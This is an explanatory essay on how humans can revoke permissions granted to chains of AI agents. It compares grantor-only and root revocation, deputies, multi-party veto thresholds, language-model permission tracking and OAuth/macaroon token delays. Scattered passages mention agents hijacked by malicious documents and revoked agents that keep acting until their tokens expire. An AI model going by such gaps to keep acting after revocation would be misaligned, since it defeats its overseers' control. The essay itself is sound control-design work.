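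Removing one distant agent is harder. Suppose agent a granted the permission to agent d, and Ana wants to remove d but keep a. As long as there is a path from r to a, and a's grant to d stands, there is a path from r to d. So somebody has to withdraw or block a's grant to d. Ana didn't make that grant, so power over her own grants is never enough to remove d and keep a, however the rest of the graph is arranged.

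If Ana can revoke only the grants she made herself, she must withdraw every one that leads to agent d to take away d's permission. Any other agent that depends on those grants loses the permission too. For example, if fifty subagents get the permission only from the planning agent, Ana can't take it from one of them without also taking it from the planning agent and the other forty-nine.

Ana could then rebuild the grants. In System R, the cascade would have deleted the planning agent's old grants, so a new grant from Ana would restore the planning agent's permission but not its subagents'. The planning agent could then readmit the forty-nine subagents, but also the one Ana wanted to remove. To prevent that, Ana could withhold the right to pass the permission on and grant it to the forty-nine herself. In a system that deletes only Ana's own grant and then looks for paths of grants, the old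 grants remain in storage, so a new grant to the planning agent would restore all fifty subagents at once.

If there is one root who is always available, Griffiths and Wade's rule satisfies the formal requirement that some human can block any permission of any agent. The requirement allows other agents to be stopped too. Broader powers of revocation mainly make blocking more precise and let someone else act when Ana can't.

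### The grantor, the root or a deputy

The case for letting only the grantor revoke a grant is that the grantor knows why it was made and whether the work still needs it. Nobody else can interrupt that work by mistake, and the system doesn't need a central record of who delegated to whom. But in a chain of AI agents, most grantors are AI agents. To remove only the reporting agent, Ana would have to ask the data agent, which might be faulty, compromised or no longer running.

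Letting Ana, the root, revoke any grant solves this, but she needs to know which grants exist. Karp (2026), in a message to a web standards mailing list, points out that revoking a delegation in the middle of a chain takes more information than deciding whether to honour a request. A service needs only proof that the agent has authority, while Ana must also identify the grant she wants to revoke, which may reveal how another company organises its agents. Karp suggests opaque identifiers, which let each delegator hold its delegate responsible without revealing the delegate's identity. Ana could then revoke a grant to "agent 4471" without learning whose agent it was. She could still stop something important without realising it, and nobody could act in her place if she were unreachable.

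Deputies can revoke an agent's permissions when the human in charge is absent. Rissanen and Seitz (2008), in *Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML*, proposed a version of this for XACML, a standard language for access policies. They don't leave revocation to the grantor, because administrators change jobs. Instead, any current administrator can revoke a policy that they could have issued. Administrators lose this power when they leave the role, even over policies they issued.

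Each deputy's power can be limited to one kind of resource. In one example, an engineering administrator issues a single policy covering both a printer and an internal web page. When Carol, a printer administrator, revokes the policy, staff lose access to the printer but not to the web page.

Rissanen and Seitz also consider letting administrators revoke policies that they could support only indirectly, through a chain of other policies. Deciding whether an access request is valid then becomes NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Whether a revocation breaks a path to a trusted policy depends on which policies the path passes through, so the system can't simply accept the first path it finds. Letting administrators revoke only policies they could support directly avoids the problem. They lose little, since revoking such a policy also invalidates everything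 that depends on it.

They also do not let the issuer of a policy specify where revocations appear, because the issuer would then control revocation. The same applies to credentials that agents issue. If the planning agent can decide where the payment service looks for revocations, it can direct the service to a list that never changes.

Rissanen and Seitz's rule would be risky if AI agents could be administrators, because an agent able to issue policies could revoke other people's policies. For systems of agents, it seems better to separate the power to stop an agent from the power to authorise it. The 2019 report by Cramer and colleagues includes a right to issue prohibitions without the right to make grants. Ana could give this right to Ben and the security officer, who could then stop any agent but not expand what it may do. This works only if prohibitions override other people's grants.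 Otherwise, a deputy who had made no grants could not stop any agent.

Deputies can also make mistakes or turn out to be untrustworthy. Cramer and Casini describe a deputy who deletes a user's access and later loses the right to make such revocations. The user still has no access, because a deletion leaves no record to reverse. In their own framework, overriding revocations are prohibitions, which become inactive when the deputy loses the right to make them. This protects against hostile deputies, but it also means that whoever can dismiss a deputy can restore the agents that the deputy stopped. The power to dismiss deputies should therefore also belong to humans.

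A reasonable arrangement would give Ana and at least one human deputy power over every grant, and let their prohibitions override everyone else's grants. Agents could still withdraw permissions they had given their own subagents, because this can only reduce the authority in the system.

### Passing on no more than one has

All of these arrangements rely on attenuation. If the graph has one root, applying the rule to each grant ensures that no agent has a permission that Ana lacked. But an agent with several delegators can still have more authority than any one of them. If the planning agent lets the data agent read invoices and the purchasing agent lets it approve payments, the data agent can do both, and Ana may have wanted to keep those permissions separate.

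A system also needs a rule for when an agent tries to grant more rights than it may pass on. System R reduces the grant to the rights that the grantor has and may pass on. This fits its definition of revocation, since removing one grant from the history can leave a later one only partly supported. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, rejects such a grant instead. Rejection seems better for AI agents, because someone should be warned when an agent tries to exceed its authority.

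Sato's draft also requires some delegations to be strictly narrower than the delegator's authority, which limits the length of a chain. Under this rule, an agent with five permitted actions can pass on at most four, and its subagent at most three. An agent with only one permitted action can't delegate it at all, so a purchasing agent that may only pay suppliers couldn't hand half its work to another agent. The ordinary rule, which lets an agent pass on all its permissions, suits such cases better.

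Permissions can limit more than which actions an agent may take. Ibrahim and Li distinguish limits on resources, conditions such as location, time, the number of further delegations, and how many people must approve. A limit of zero further delegations means the agent can't delegate, and a limit of one allows a single further step. Each kind of limit is easy to compare on its own, but it's unclear whether permission to edit every proposal for one hour is narrower than permission to edit one proposal for a month. Ibrahim and Li leave such comparisons to whoever designs the policies for a particular field.

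An agent may also create something new from data it can read. System R lets users define views, which show the current data in tables. The creator of a view gets no rights over it that they lack over the underlying tables. If they lose all their rights over those tables, System R deletes the view, and everyone they shared it with loses access to it. But Griffiths and Wade exclude the case where an authorised user copies data into a table that others can read. If the data agent has already copied the supplier list, revoking its permission to read the database doesn't remove the copy.

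### A proof that every chain starts with a human

Ibrahim and Li's proof that agents' access traces back to humans uses an overlay, an extra set of rules on top of an organisation's existing permissions. For each permission r on an object o, the set of those allowed becomes:

allowed(r, o) = original(r, o) ∪ (in-scope(o) ∩ chain(r, o))

Here original(r, o) is the set of people and other principals whom the old rules allow. In-scope(o) is the set of agents with an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the object. Chain(r, o) is the set of agents that the delegation rules connect to somebody with the permission. The human-rooted delegation lemma, numbered 5.2, is:

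a ∈ chain(r, o) ⟹ ∃u ∈ U : u ∈ original(r, o) and u ⇝⁺ a

U is the set of humans who can start a delegation, and u ⇝⁺ a means that a chain of one or more currently valid delegations leads from u to a. Every agent's chain starts with a human who has the permission under the old rules.

The overlay has six conditions. The names it adds must not clash with existing ones (A1). Chains can start only from humans (A2), and those humans must already have the permission (A3). Agents must be separate from all existing principals (A4). The combined rules must have no circular definitions that the authorisation software can't evaluate (A5). If agents inherit a permission from a folder to the documents in it, people must inherit it in the same way (A6).

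The lemma is proved as follows. If the chain starts from a holder of the permission on the object itself, that holder is human by A2 and has the permission by A3. If it starts from a folder above the object, the same argument applies to the folder, and by A6 the holder's permission on the folder also applies to the object. By A4, no agent can gain access through the old rules.

Corollary 5.4 covers revocation. The system refuses any agent that no longer has both a valid chain from a human with the permission and a session in the right scope. An agent can lose either one when somebody removes delegations, sessions or other records that the overlay added, or when a condition such as an expiry time no longer holds. The main theorem also covers Ana losing her own permission, because she then no longer counts as an authorised human. When she leaves the company, her agents lose the access they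 had through her, and nobody has to find them first.

The corollary applies only after somebody has removed a delegation, so it doesn't establish that Ana can remove one. In the proposed architecture, a component called the relations writer adds and removes delegations in response to events, and Ibrahim and Li don't specify which humans can give it commands. The guarantee also applies only to actions that pass through an enforcement point. If Ana always has the power to delete her own delegations, the corollary and the result for a single root together give her a reliable way to stop everything.

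A2 is the condition most likely to fail in practice. If an administrator registers a deployment script as a user, the script will count as a human in the mathematics.

### Proposals before the IETF

Individuals have submitted several drafts on agent delegation to the IETF, but none of those described here is an adopted standard. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless updated, and each carries a notice to cite it only as work in progress.

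*Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), a draft that expired in October, starts every chain from a "human identity root". This root is a role, not an account or a global identifier, and the draft leaves open how to verify the person in it. Whoever issued a delegation can revoke it, which invalidates all later steps. This is the grantor's rule with a full cascade, so Ana could stop the whole chain but couldn't remove only its last agent. The draft doesn't define a protocol for distributing revocations.

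Sato's draft, last updated in September 2026, is much more detailed. Agents act under signed mandates, and a registry records which mandate authorised which. A cascading revocation finds every descendant of the revoked mandate and adds them all to a list of revoked mandates in one step, so the person revoking doesn't need to know what the descendants are. Ending the agents' running sessions is a separate step that can take longer.

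The draft lists eight triggers for revocation:

| Trigger | What happens to agents further down | Who can let the work continue |
|---|---|---|
| R-1: breach of a basic prohibition | All lose authority | A human principal |
| R-2: action outside the mandate | All lose authority | A human principal |
| R-3: no response to a control signal | Decided case by case | The operator |
| R-4: limit on irreversible actions | All lose authority | A human principal |
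| R-5: scheduled rotation | No effect | The operator |
| R-6: order from the operator | The operator chooses | The operator |
| R-7: agents waiting on each other indefinitely | All agents involved stop | A human principal |
| R-8: suspected compromise | All lose authority | A human principal |

A new mandate to continue interrupted work must refer to the revoked mandate and can't be broader than it. For five of the triggers, the operator can't issue the new mandate without approval from a human principal, which prevents an automated system from quietly undoing a serious revocation.

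But the list doesn't include a user like Ana changing her mind. Her order would presumably go through the operator, as R-6. The operator could then revoke only the planning agent's mandate and leave its subagents with theirs. It could also restart the work without asking her. It would have to notify her, by default within 300 seconds, and she could revoke the new mandate within that period. R-5 also fits poorly with the draft's general statement that revoking a coordinating agent's mandate cascades to all its descendants. During a scheduled rotation, the descendants keep working after the agent that authorised them loses its session. This avoids interruptions, but if nobody replaces that agent, they have no active agent above them.

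## Agents authorised by more than one party

When every agent's permissions come from one human, she can stop them all by withdrawing her grants. Ana can't stop the data agent this way, because Ben has also authorised it to read the supplier database. Whether the agent should keep reading the database after Ana withdraws her grant depends on how the two grants combine. The system can't apply a rule for combining them unless it has recorded both.

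### What one withdrawal should remove

*VERA* lets an agent keep a permission while any path of valid grants from a root remains, a rule called disjunctive authority. Let reach(G) be the set of agents with such a path in a delegation graph G, and let e be a grant that somebody withdraws. The agents that should lose the permission are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so T contains the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it, because every path to them used the withdrawn grant. A program can find T by tracing the graph twice, once with the grant and once without it.

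Two small graphs show how simpler methods go wrong. In the first, a root delegates to A and B, which both delegate to C, and C delegates to D. In the second, the root delegates to A, A to C, and C to D, but D belongs to another organisation. In both, A withdraws its grant to C.

| | Shared agent | Chain across a border |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a path before | A, B, C, D | A, C, D |
| Agents with a path after | A, B, C, D | A |
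| Agents that should lose the permission (T) | None | C, D |
| Simpler method | Remove C and everything below it | Remove C and everything below it in A's organisation |
| Agents it removes | C, D | C |
| Error | Two agents too many | One agent too few |

In the first graph, C still has its permission from B, so a full cascade interrupts two agents unnecessarily. In the second, a full cascade would be correct. But if A's organisation can revoke only its own agents' permissions, D keeps a permission that no longer has any support.

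Real systems use both methods. A full cascade is exact when every agent has one delegator, and the Agent Passport System, a proposal submitted to the IETF, requires this. Cascades stop at the boundaries between organisations because each organisation manages its permissions separately. For example, only the server that issued an OAuth token, a common credential for online services, can revoke it.

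Under-revocation is the more dangerous error, since it leaves an agent acting without authority. A full cascade that can cross borders prevents this after a single withdrawal, because every agent that depended on the grant is below it. In an emergency, Ana might reasonably prefer a full cascade and then restore the agents she didn't need to stop.

### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose Ana and Ben both decide that the data agent should stop reading the database. Ana withdraws the planning agent's grant at the same moment as Ben withdraws his own. One server processes Ana's order, finds Ben's grant and leaves the data agent's access in place. Another server processes Ben's order, finds the planning agent's grant and also leaves the access in place. Each server has calculated T correctly for the order it received, but the data agent keeps its access even though no grant remains.

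For a set of withdrawn grants R, the correct calculation removes all of them before looking for paths:

T(R, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

Revoking several grants together generally has a larger result than revoking each one separately and combining the results. If one server handles Ana's revocation order and another handles Ben's, the combined result can be too small because both servers compare their order with the original graph. A single server would get the right answer if it processed Ana's order, updated the graph and then processed Ben's. Servers in different organisations would first have to see each other's updates, so *VERA* recommends that revocation systems accept a set of grants and calculate the result for the whole set.

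*VERA* sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants to the same agent from 200 random graphs of 80 agents each. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets, and as many as five in some. The sets were chosen to expose the problem, so 21% isn't an estimate of how often it happens in practice. But simultaneous withdrawals are likely in an emergency, for example when someone steals a key that several delegators share.

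### How the simpler methods performed

*VERA* also tested the methods on workflows in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. The test used seven fixed workflows and 18 variants of a customer-support workflow, which gave 25 combinations of workflow and input. Each ran 20 times, producing 500 traces and 2,000 signed records of one agent delegating to another. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one delegator, and in 8 of those 13, an agent was shared across organisations.

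The test then withdrew grants one at a time, 1,960 times in total, and compared the agents that each method removed with T:

| Method | Exactly right | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate T for the withdrawn grant | 100% | None, since T defines the right answer |
| Recheck every agent against the complete graph | 100% | None, but the checker needs the complete graph |
| Full cascade | 35.7% | Removed the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another delegator |
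| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% | Removed too few agents in all 880 cases where T crossed a border |

Revoking every permission the recipient holds, as a system does when it cancels an agent's certificate, also removed the shared agent in all 320 cases. Revoking everything is the right response to a stolen key, but it is too broad for withdrawing one grant.

The 1,960 withdrawals probably amount to 98 different ones, because *VERA* repeats each workflow 20 times. Repetition tests whether the software gives consistent results, but it adds no new graphs. When *VERA* counts each combination once, a full cascade removes too much for 47% of grants (95% confidence interval 29% to 65%). The researchers also designed the workflows themselves.

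Shared agents seem to be common in software by outside developers. Of the 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 LangGraph applications, 31 had a component with more than one incoming arrow. These arrows show the order in which components run, which doesn't always reflect a grant of permission.

### What VERA assumes and leaves out

A supplier's server may need to check a revocation without seeing another company's entire delegation graph. *VERA* therefore presents the result as a proof. The proof includes an unbroken path of signed grants from a root to each agent that keeps its permission. For each agent that loses it, the proof includes a signed list of every grant that agent ever accepted, and any unrevoked grant on the list must come from another agent that is also losing the permission. Together, the two groups of agents must match a signed list of every agent that had the permission.

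These lists stop someone from making an agent look unsupported by hiding one of its grants. In the LangGraph test, the checker rejected all 260 attempts to leave something out and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to make them. Checking a proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took about 464 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on signatures. A service runs this check once for each revocation, not for every action.

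The proof holds only if the organisations running the agents don't sign false or contradictory records and the checker already has their public keys. The graph also can't contain loops, so when an agent calls an earlier agent again, that call appears as a new point in the graph.

*VERA*'s largest omission is the delivery of revocations, which it leaves to another system. The proof is correct only for the revocations that the checker has received. If Ana's order never reaches the supplier database, the database can check every signature correctly, find a valid path to the data agent and wrongly let it read.

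The organisation that runs the delegating agent must sign the revocation, so the power to revoke stays with the grantor's side, much as in System R. If another firm runs the planning agent, Ana can't withdraw that agent's grant to the data agent herself. *VERA* calculates what a revocation should remove, but doesn't ensure that a human can order one.

### Who can stop the data agent?

Under disjunctive authority, Ana can't stop the data agent while Ben's grant stands. The 320 shared agents that survived in the LangGraph test kept doing work that somebody else had authorised, but they also kept running after one of their delegators had tried to withdraw. Whether a full cascade removes too much in these cases depends on what the grants mean. If C needed permission from both A and B, losing A's grant should stop C and D, and the full cascade would be right.

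Zhu and Wang describe such rules by listing the smallest groups of roots whose support is enough for an agent to act. If either Ana or Ben is enough, the groups are {Ana} and {Ben}. If both are necessary, the only group is {Ana, Ben}. People can stop the agent by withdrawing their support if together they include at least one member of every group.

Suppose the company's security officer can also authorise the data agent:

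| Support needed to act | Smallest sufficient groups | Who can stop it by withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | {Ana}, {Ben}, {officer} | All three together |
| Any two people | {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, officer}, {Ben, officer} | Any two |
| All three people | {Ana, Ben, officer} | Any one |

If an agent needs the support of k out of n people, it takes n − k + 1 of them to stop it, so the fewer supporters an agent needs, the more people it takes to stop it. Only the last row satisfies the formal rule, which requires that a single human be able to block the permission.

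Under a veto rule, any one person can authorise the agent and any one person can prohibit it, with prohibitions taking precedence over grants. Ana can then stop the data agent even though Ben did not need her approval to use it.

Whether Ana should have this power depends on why she wants to stop the agent. If she has changed her mind about the furniture, she has no reason to interrupt Ben's report. Each request could name the person it serves, so that revoking her permission would end only the work done for her. The system would also have to prevent her unfinished work from continuing under Ben's authority. But if a malicious document has taken control of the data agent, the agent is dangerous whoever it is working for, and Ana should be able to stop it completely.

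### What each rule costs

If any one grant is enough, work continues when a delegator leaves or makes a mistake, but no one person can stop a dangerous agent. This rule suits people who could each have authorised the work independently, as Ana and Ben could, but not people who are supposed to check different things. A purchase might need a request from an employee, approval from a manager and money from the finance department, and none of these can replace the others.

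*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, therefore requires every relevant principal's authority by default. Designers can allow any one principal to suffice, but they have to declare this and say who qualifies. For example, a hospital might let any senior clinician authorise an emergency exception. Requiring everyone's authority is the safer default for new actions, but with the data agent, Ben would lose access if Ana left the company, and his report would have to wait for her approval.

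Banks have long dealt with this problem in joint accounts. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 1979518*, a 2020 British decision, concerned a man who believed that HSBC had blocked his former partner from their joint account. She had withdrawn £5,900. Under the bank's terms, either holder could withdraw money alone until one of them reported a dispute. The bank could then require both to approve any payment.

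The ombudsman thought it unlikely that HSBC would have blocked only one holder. The other holder could then have emptied the account, or overdrawn it and left the blocked holder liable for the debt. Under the bank's terms, either holder can stop withdrawals, but only by giving up the power to withdraw alone. A similar rule for agents would discourage people from using a veto to gain an advantage. It would do little to discourage somebody like Ana, who no longer needs the agent.

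A freeze can last for years. In *DRN 4730583*, a 2024 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, a man had reported a dispute to Santander in 2020 after the other holder of their shared account moved much of the balance to a personal account. The bank froze the rest. He later lost contact with the other holder. Four years on, he still couldn't use the money and was himself paying the storage bills it was meant to cover.

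The opposite mistake can be just as costly. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6311356*, a customer told Santander about a dispute in March 2025. The bank wrongly told him that the account effectively needed two signatures, and it didn't add a block. The money was then withdrawn, which made it harder for him to pursue his claim.

A freeze therefore needs somebody who can end it. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) points out that a person who controls all the agents can settle any conflict between them. Independent parties have nobody with that authority unless they agree on someone in advance. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent both assume a single controlling party, so neither specifies who decides between Ana and Ben.

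Qian and colleagues propose a protocol in which agents announce changes before making them. If two plans conflict and nobody resolves the conflict in time, the protocol freezes the disputed resources until an authorised person decides. The freeze blocks changes, so it presumably wouldn't stop a data agent that only reads.

A threshold, such as two out of three people, is a compromise between a veto and unanimity. Suppose Ana, Ben and the security officer can each be reached in time with a probability of 90%, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly ordering a stop during a year. If these chances are independent, the results are:

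| People needed to stop the agent | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two people to stop an agent makes wrongful stops about a hundred times rarer, but makes it 28 times as likely that nobody can stop it in time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because people in the same company take the same holidays and use the same telephone network.

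Attackers can also exploit a threshold. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) discusses wallets that need several parties to sign each payment. An attacker who compromises too few signers to reach the threshold can't steal the money, but may still disconnect enough signers to prevent any payment. The same attack leaves an agent unable to act if several parties must approve its actions, but leaves it running if several parties must agree to stop it.

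Blockchain projects offer some evidence on speed, because many have emergency powers to halt their own software. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) models the choice of who holds this power as a trade-off between the everyday risk of giving it to a few people and the damage done while a larger group decides. *Legitimate Overrides*, a post about the same research, covers 705 incidents. Small groups of signers from the project's own team took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, elected or appointed councils took about 90 minutes, and votes by all members took days. These groups may have faced different kinds of incident, so their size might not explain the whole difference.

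Projects have adjusted their thresholds in response to such delays. The cryptocurrency exchange Balancer reduced the signatures needed for its emergency powers from four out of seven to three out of seven to allow a faster response, according to its documentation page *Emergency subDAO*. Some developers think one signature is too few. *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion on a security company's forum, opens with the objection that one person could time a pause to harm someone in particular. Similarly, a disloyal employee could pause the purchasing agent an hour before a discount expires.

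For most AI agents, it is probably best to let any one of several named people stop the agent, but require two of them to restart it. One person can then stop a dangerous agent without waiting for a second, and two can reverse a wrongful stop. This arrangement is less suitable where an interruption could itself cause serious harm, as with an agent that manages hospital equipment. In such cases, one person could switch the agent to a restricted mode, and a full stop could require two people.

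These rules give power only to people who have authorised the agent or hold an office. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should count when an agent affects people who have never dealt with it. The suppliers in Ana's database have no say in who reads it, although they might have the most to lose.

### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

Each of these rules requires the system to record who supports an agent. Many systems record only what each agent may do now. *ResidualAuth* shows that even when this record is accurate, it may not be enough to carry out the next revocation correctly.

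Its example has two worlds, A and B. In both, an organisation has granted a permission to Agent 1, Agent 1 has granted it to Agent 2, and Agent 2 has scheduled a data export. In World B, the organisation has also granted the permission directly to Agent 2. Each agent has the same access in both worlds. Even a complete list of who can reach whom through a chain of grants is identical, because the organisation can already reach Agent 2 through Agent 1.

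The organisation then revokes its grant to Agent 1. In World A, Agent 2 loses its only source of permission and the system must refuse the export. In World B, the direct grant remains and the export may go ahead. A system that had recorded only current access, or only who could reach whom, couldn't distinguish the two worlds.

*ResidualAuth* proves that with N agents besides the root and one permission, there can be at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories that are identical in who can reach whom, yet any two of them require different decisions after some future sequence of events. For ten agents, this minimum is 2^45, or about 35 trillion histories.

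The proof arranges the agents in a line, with the root at the front, and has each one grant the permission to the next, so each can reach everyone further along. Any grant that skips over at least one agent is a shortcut, and adding it doesn't change who can reach whom. With ten agents plus the root, there are 55 possible forward grants. Ten of them form the line, and the other 45 are shortcuts that can each be present or absent.

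One can test whether a particular shortcut exists by revoking every other grant to the agent at its end. If that agent can still act, the shortcut exists. Therefore, if two histories differ in any shortcut, making these same revocations in both leads to different decisions.

The storage needed is small, because 45 yes-or-no facts fit into six bytes. The difficulty is that a system has to keep the right facts. The formulas in *ResidualAuth* give these approximate minimums for ten agents and one permission:

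| What the system allows | Bits it must store |
|---|---|
| Grants, but no revocation | 11 |
| Revocation, with one delegator per agent | 32 |
| Revocation, with any number of delegators | 100 |

Without revocation, a system only needs to record which agents have the permission. If permissions can be revoked and any number of delegators can grant the same one to an agent, the storage needed grows with the square of the number of agents. A thousand agents then need about a million bits for each permission, which is only 125 kilobytes.

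Limiting each agent to one delegator saves memory and makes revocation easier to predict, because a full cascade is then always correct. Ana and Ben would each need a separate data agent, and Ana could stop hers without affecting Ben's. But this system can't represent World B, in which Agent 2 keeps working after losing one of its two delegators. For a company's most powerful agents, simpler control may be worth more than this backup.

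A system that discards some of the information will make mistakes. Suppose each of the 45 shortcuts is equally likely to be present or absent, and somebody asks about one at random. *ResidualAuth* proves that a system retaining half of the information must be wrong at least 11% of the time on average. A system retaining none will be wrong half the time on average. Further computing, including longer reasoning by a language model, doesn't change these limits unless the system can consult the original record again.

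### Can language models keep track of permissions?

*ResidualAuth* tested language models on pairs of cases like the two worlds. The two cases in each pair had the same current access, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it answered both correctly, so a model that always refused would score zero.

Four models with downloadable weights first received an extract of the events, limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Three got none of the 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When the researchers added a trusted "allow" or "deny" decision for the question, three models got all 16 pairs right and one got 15. When they instead added a fake decision in the same format, based on no information about the grants, no model got any pair right. The models could follow a correct decision but couldn't reliably work one out from the extract.

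GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, got none of 32 pairs right from the extracts but 30 right from the full history. With this model, the extracts for the two cases in each pair were identical, so nothing could have distinguished them. Poor results from the extracts therefore don't show that language models are bad at reasoning about permissions.

A harder test asked two of the open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, to maintain their own record. They saw eight events at a time and rewrote a memory of up to 1,024 tokens after each batch, without knowing which revocation or question would come later. The figures are pairs answered correctly out of 96:

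| Information available when answering | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact record of the grants | 94 | 88 |
| The full history of events | 90 | 86 |
| The model's own memory | 57 | 61 |

The exact record always fitted within the same limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the lower scores. Some memories kept a grant but lost the earlier grant it depended on. Gemma also made mistakes when its memories contained the necessary information. In the tests with expiry dates, a simple program could answer the test questions correctly from Gemma's memories in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

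These tests used artificial cases and few models, and stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes. A separate experiment suggests that checking a model's proposals before carrying them out can keep its mistakes from taking effect. In one set of 128 cases, the software carried out whatever Qwen proposed, including eight unauthorised actions. In another set of 128, a program first checked each proposal against a trusted record of grants, and it blocked all eight unauthorised actions that Qwen proposed. The program needs the same information as the model about who granted what, so if Ben's grant is missing from its record, it will stop his report when Ana withdraws.

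## How long a revoked agent can keep acting

Once a system has worked out that the purchasing agent should lose its permission, the agent can keep paying suppliers until the payment service starts refusing its requests. How long this takes depends mostly on how the service checks credentials. Many web services use OAuth, a standard that lets people give programs limited access to their accounts without sharing passwords.

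### How OAuth tokens stop working

When Ana approves the purchasing agent's access to the payment service, an authorisation server issues the agent an access token and a refresh token. The agent presents the access token with every request to the service. When that token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke an access token or a refresh token. The program holding the token sends it to the authorisation server, which confirms that the token belongs to that program and invalidates it. Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends support for revoking access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, revoking the refresh token stops the agent from getting new access tokens, but its current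 one works until it expires.

In this procedure, the agent revokes its own token, which doesn't help Ana if the agent is malfunctioning. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that users may also revoke access, but they leave the method to each server, so Ana depends on whatever her server offers, such as a button on a settings page.

Whether the button works at once depends on the kind of access token. Some tokens are only identifiers that the payment service has to look up with the authorisation server, so revoking one takes effect at the next request. Self-contained tokens carry the details of the permission, so the payment service can check them without contacting another server. Revoking one changes a record that the payment service never reads, and the service keeps accepting the token until it expires.

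A service can avoid this by asking the authorisation server whether a token is still active, using the method described in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). Services may store the answer to save time, but if the payment service stores answers for five minutes, a token can keep working for up to five minutes after it is revoked. If the service stores nothing, every payment has to wait for an answer.

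Richer gives no rule for what a service should do when the authorisation server doesn't answer. If the payment service accepts the token anyway, anyone who cuts its link to the authorisation server can keep a revoked agent active. If it rejects the token, an outage at the authorisation server stops every payment.

A June 2025 standard for small devices, published by the RFC Editor, offers a compromise. The authorisation server keeps a list of revoked tokens, so services don't have to ask about each token separately. The delay then depends on how recently a service updated its copy of the list.

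The most common remedy is to make access tokens expire quickly, but an agent can still act many times before then. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about web interfaces, points out that an agent that takes 100 actions a second can take 90,000 before a fifteen-minute token expires.

### Tokens that agents can narrow and pass on

To give a subagent part of its access, an agent can use OAuth's token exchange procedure to ask the authorisation server for a narrower token. This takes time, but the server then has a record of both tokens. mytoken, a university token service, uses such records to revoke a token and all its subtokens in one request with a "recursive" setting. A token can revoke its own subtokens, but needs a special permission to revoke any others.

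Agents don't always need to contact the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, introduced tokens that anyone holding one can narrow and pass on offline. Macaroons use a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Suppose the supplier database issues a macaroon to the planning agent, which adds two restrictions and gives the result to the data agent:

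s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "furniture suppliers only")

Only the database knows the key K. The planning agent receives s₀, uses it to calculate s₁ and s₂, and gives the data agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂. The data agent can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the next key. It can't remove a restriction, because it would need s₀ or s₁. When the data agent makes a request, the database repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with s₂.

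The database receives no information about the data agent's token until the agent uses it. This makes delegation fast, but there is no central list of tokens to revoke.

Birgisson and colleagues nevertheless write that macaroons "excel" at the common methods of revocation. A macaroon can expire within seconds or require a fresh proof from another service. The database can check a list of revoked tokens, or the system can divide the authority between several credentials that the agent must collect each time. If the database keeps K in a table, it can also delete K, which invalidates the original macaroon and every token derived from it. This works if Ana wants to stop the planning agent and every agent below it, but not if she wants to stop only one subagent.

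Biscuits are a similar kind of token. According to the Biscuit library's documentation on docs.rs, each block of a token has its own revocation identifier, and two separately created tokens have different identifiers even when their contents are the same. A narrowed token still contains the earlier blocks. A service that has the identifier from the planning agent's token on its list can therefore refuse every token derived from that one, including tokens it has not received before, but someone still has to send the identifier to every service.

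*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, calls revocation "largely unsolved" for this reason. If Ana revokes the planning agent's access, there is no clear mechanism for immediately sending her order down a chain of tokens that agents have passed on offline. This is compatible with what Birgisson and colleagues claim, because macaroons give a single service good ways to refuse a token, while the OpenID Foundation is concerned with notifying every service that it should refuse one.

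The paper recommends the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for sending security events between organisations. It also describes commands an identity provider can send to a service to end a user's session. Since neither can guarantee that every service receives the message in time, the paper suggests credentials that work for only a fixed number of actions.

It also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. A hijacked agent that has lost its tokens may still be registered with the authorisation server and trusted by other organisations. Unless Ana also removes that registration, the agent may be able to get new tokens.

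### Four strategies compared

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares the idea of a fixed number of actions with three other strategies. It treats a token as a stored copy of a permission, which can become outdated in the same way as a processor's stored copy of a value when another processor changes that value. Processor designers have studied for decades how long an outdated copy can survive.

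Suppose an agent takes v actions per tick, the unit of time in Parakhin's simulation. The limits on what it can do after a revocation follow from a few lines of arithmetic:

- Under a push strategy, the issuer sends out a revocation message, which takes d ticks to arrive. The agent keeps acting in the meantime, so it takes at most v × d actions.
- Under check on use, the system confirms the permission every c ticks. In the worst case, Ana revokes it just after a check. The next check comes c ticks later and its result takes another d ticks, which gives v × (d + c) actions.
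- Under expiry, a token lasts T ticks and nobody checks it in between. If Ana revokes it just after the agent receives it, the agent can take v × T actions.
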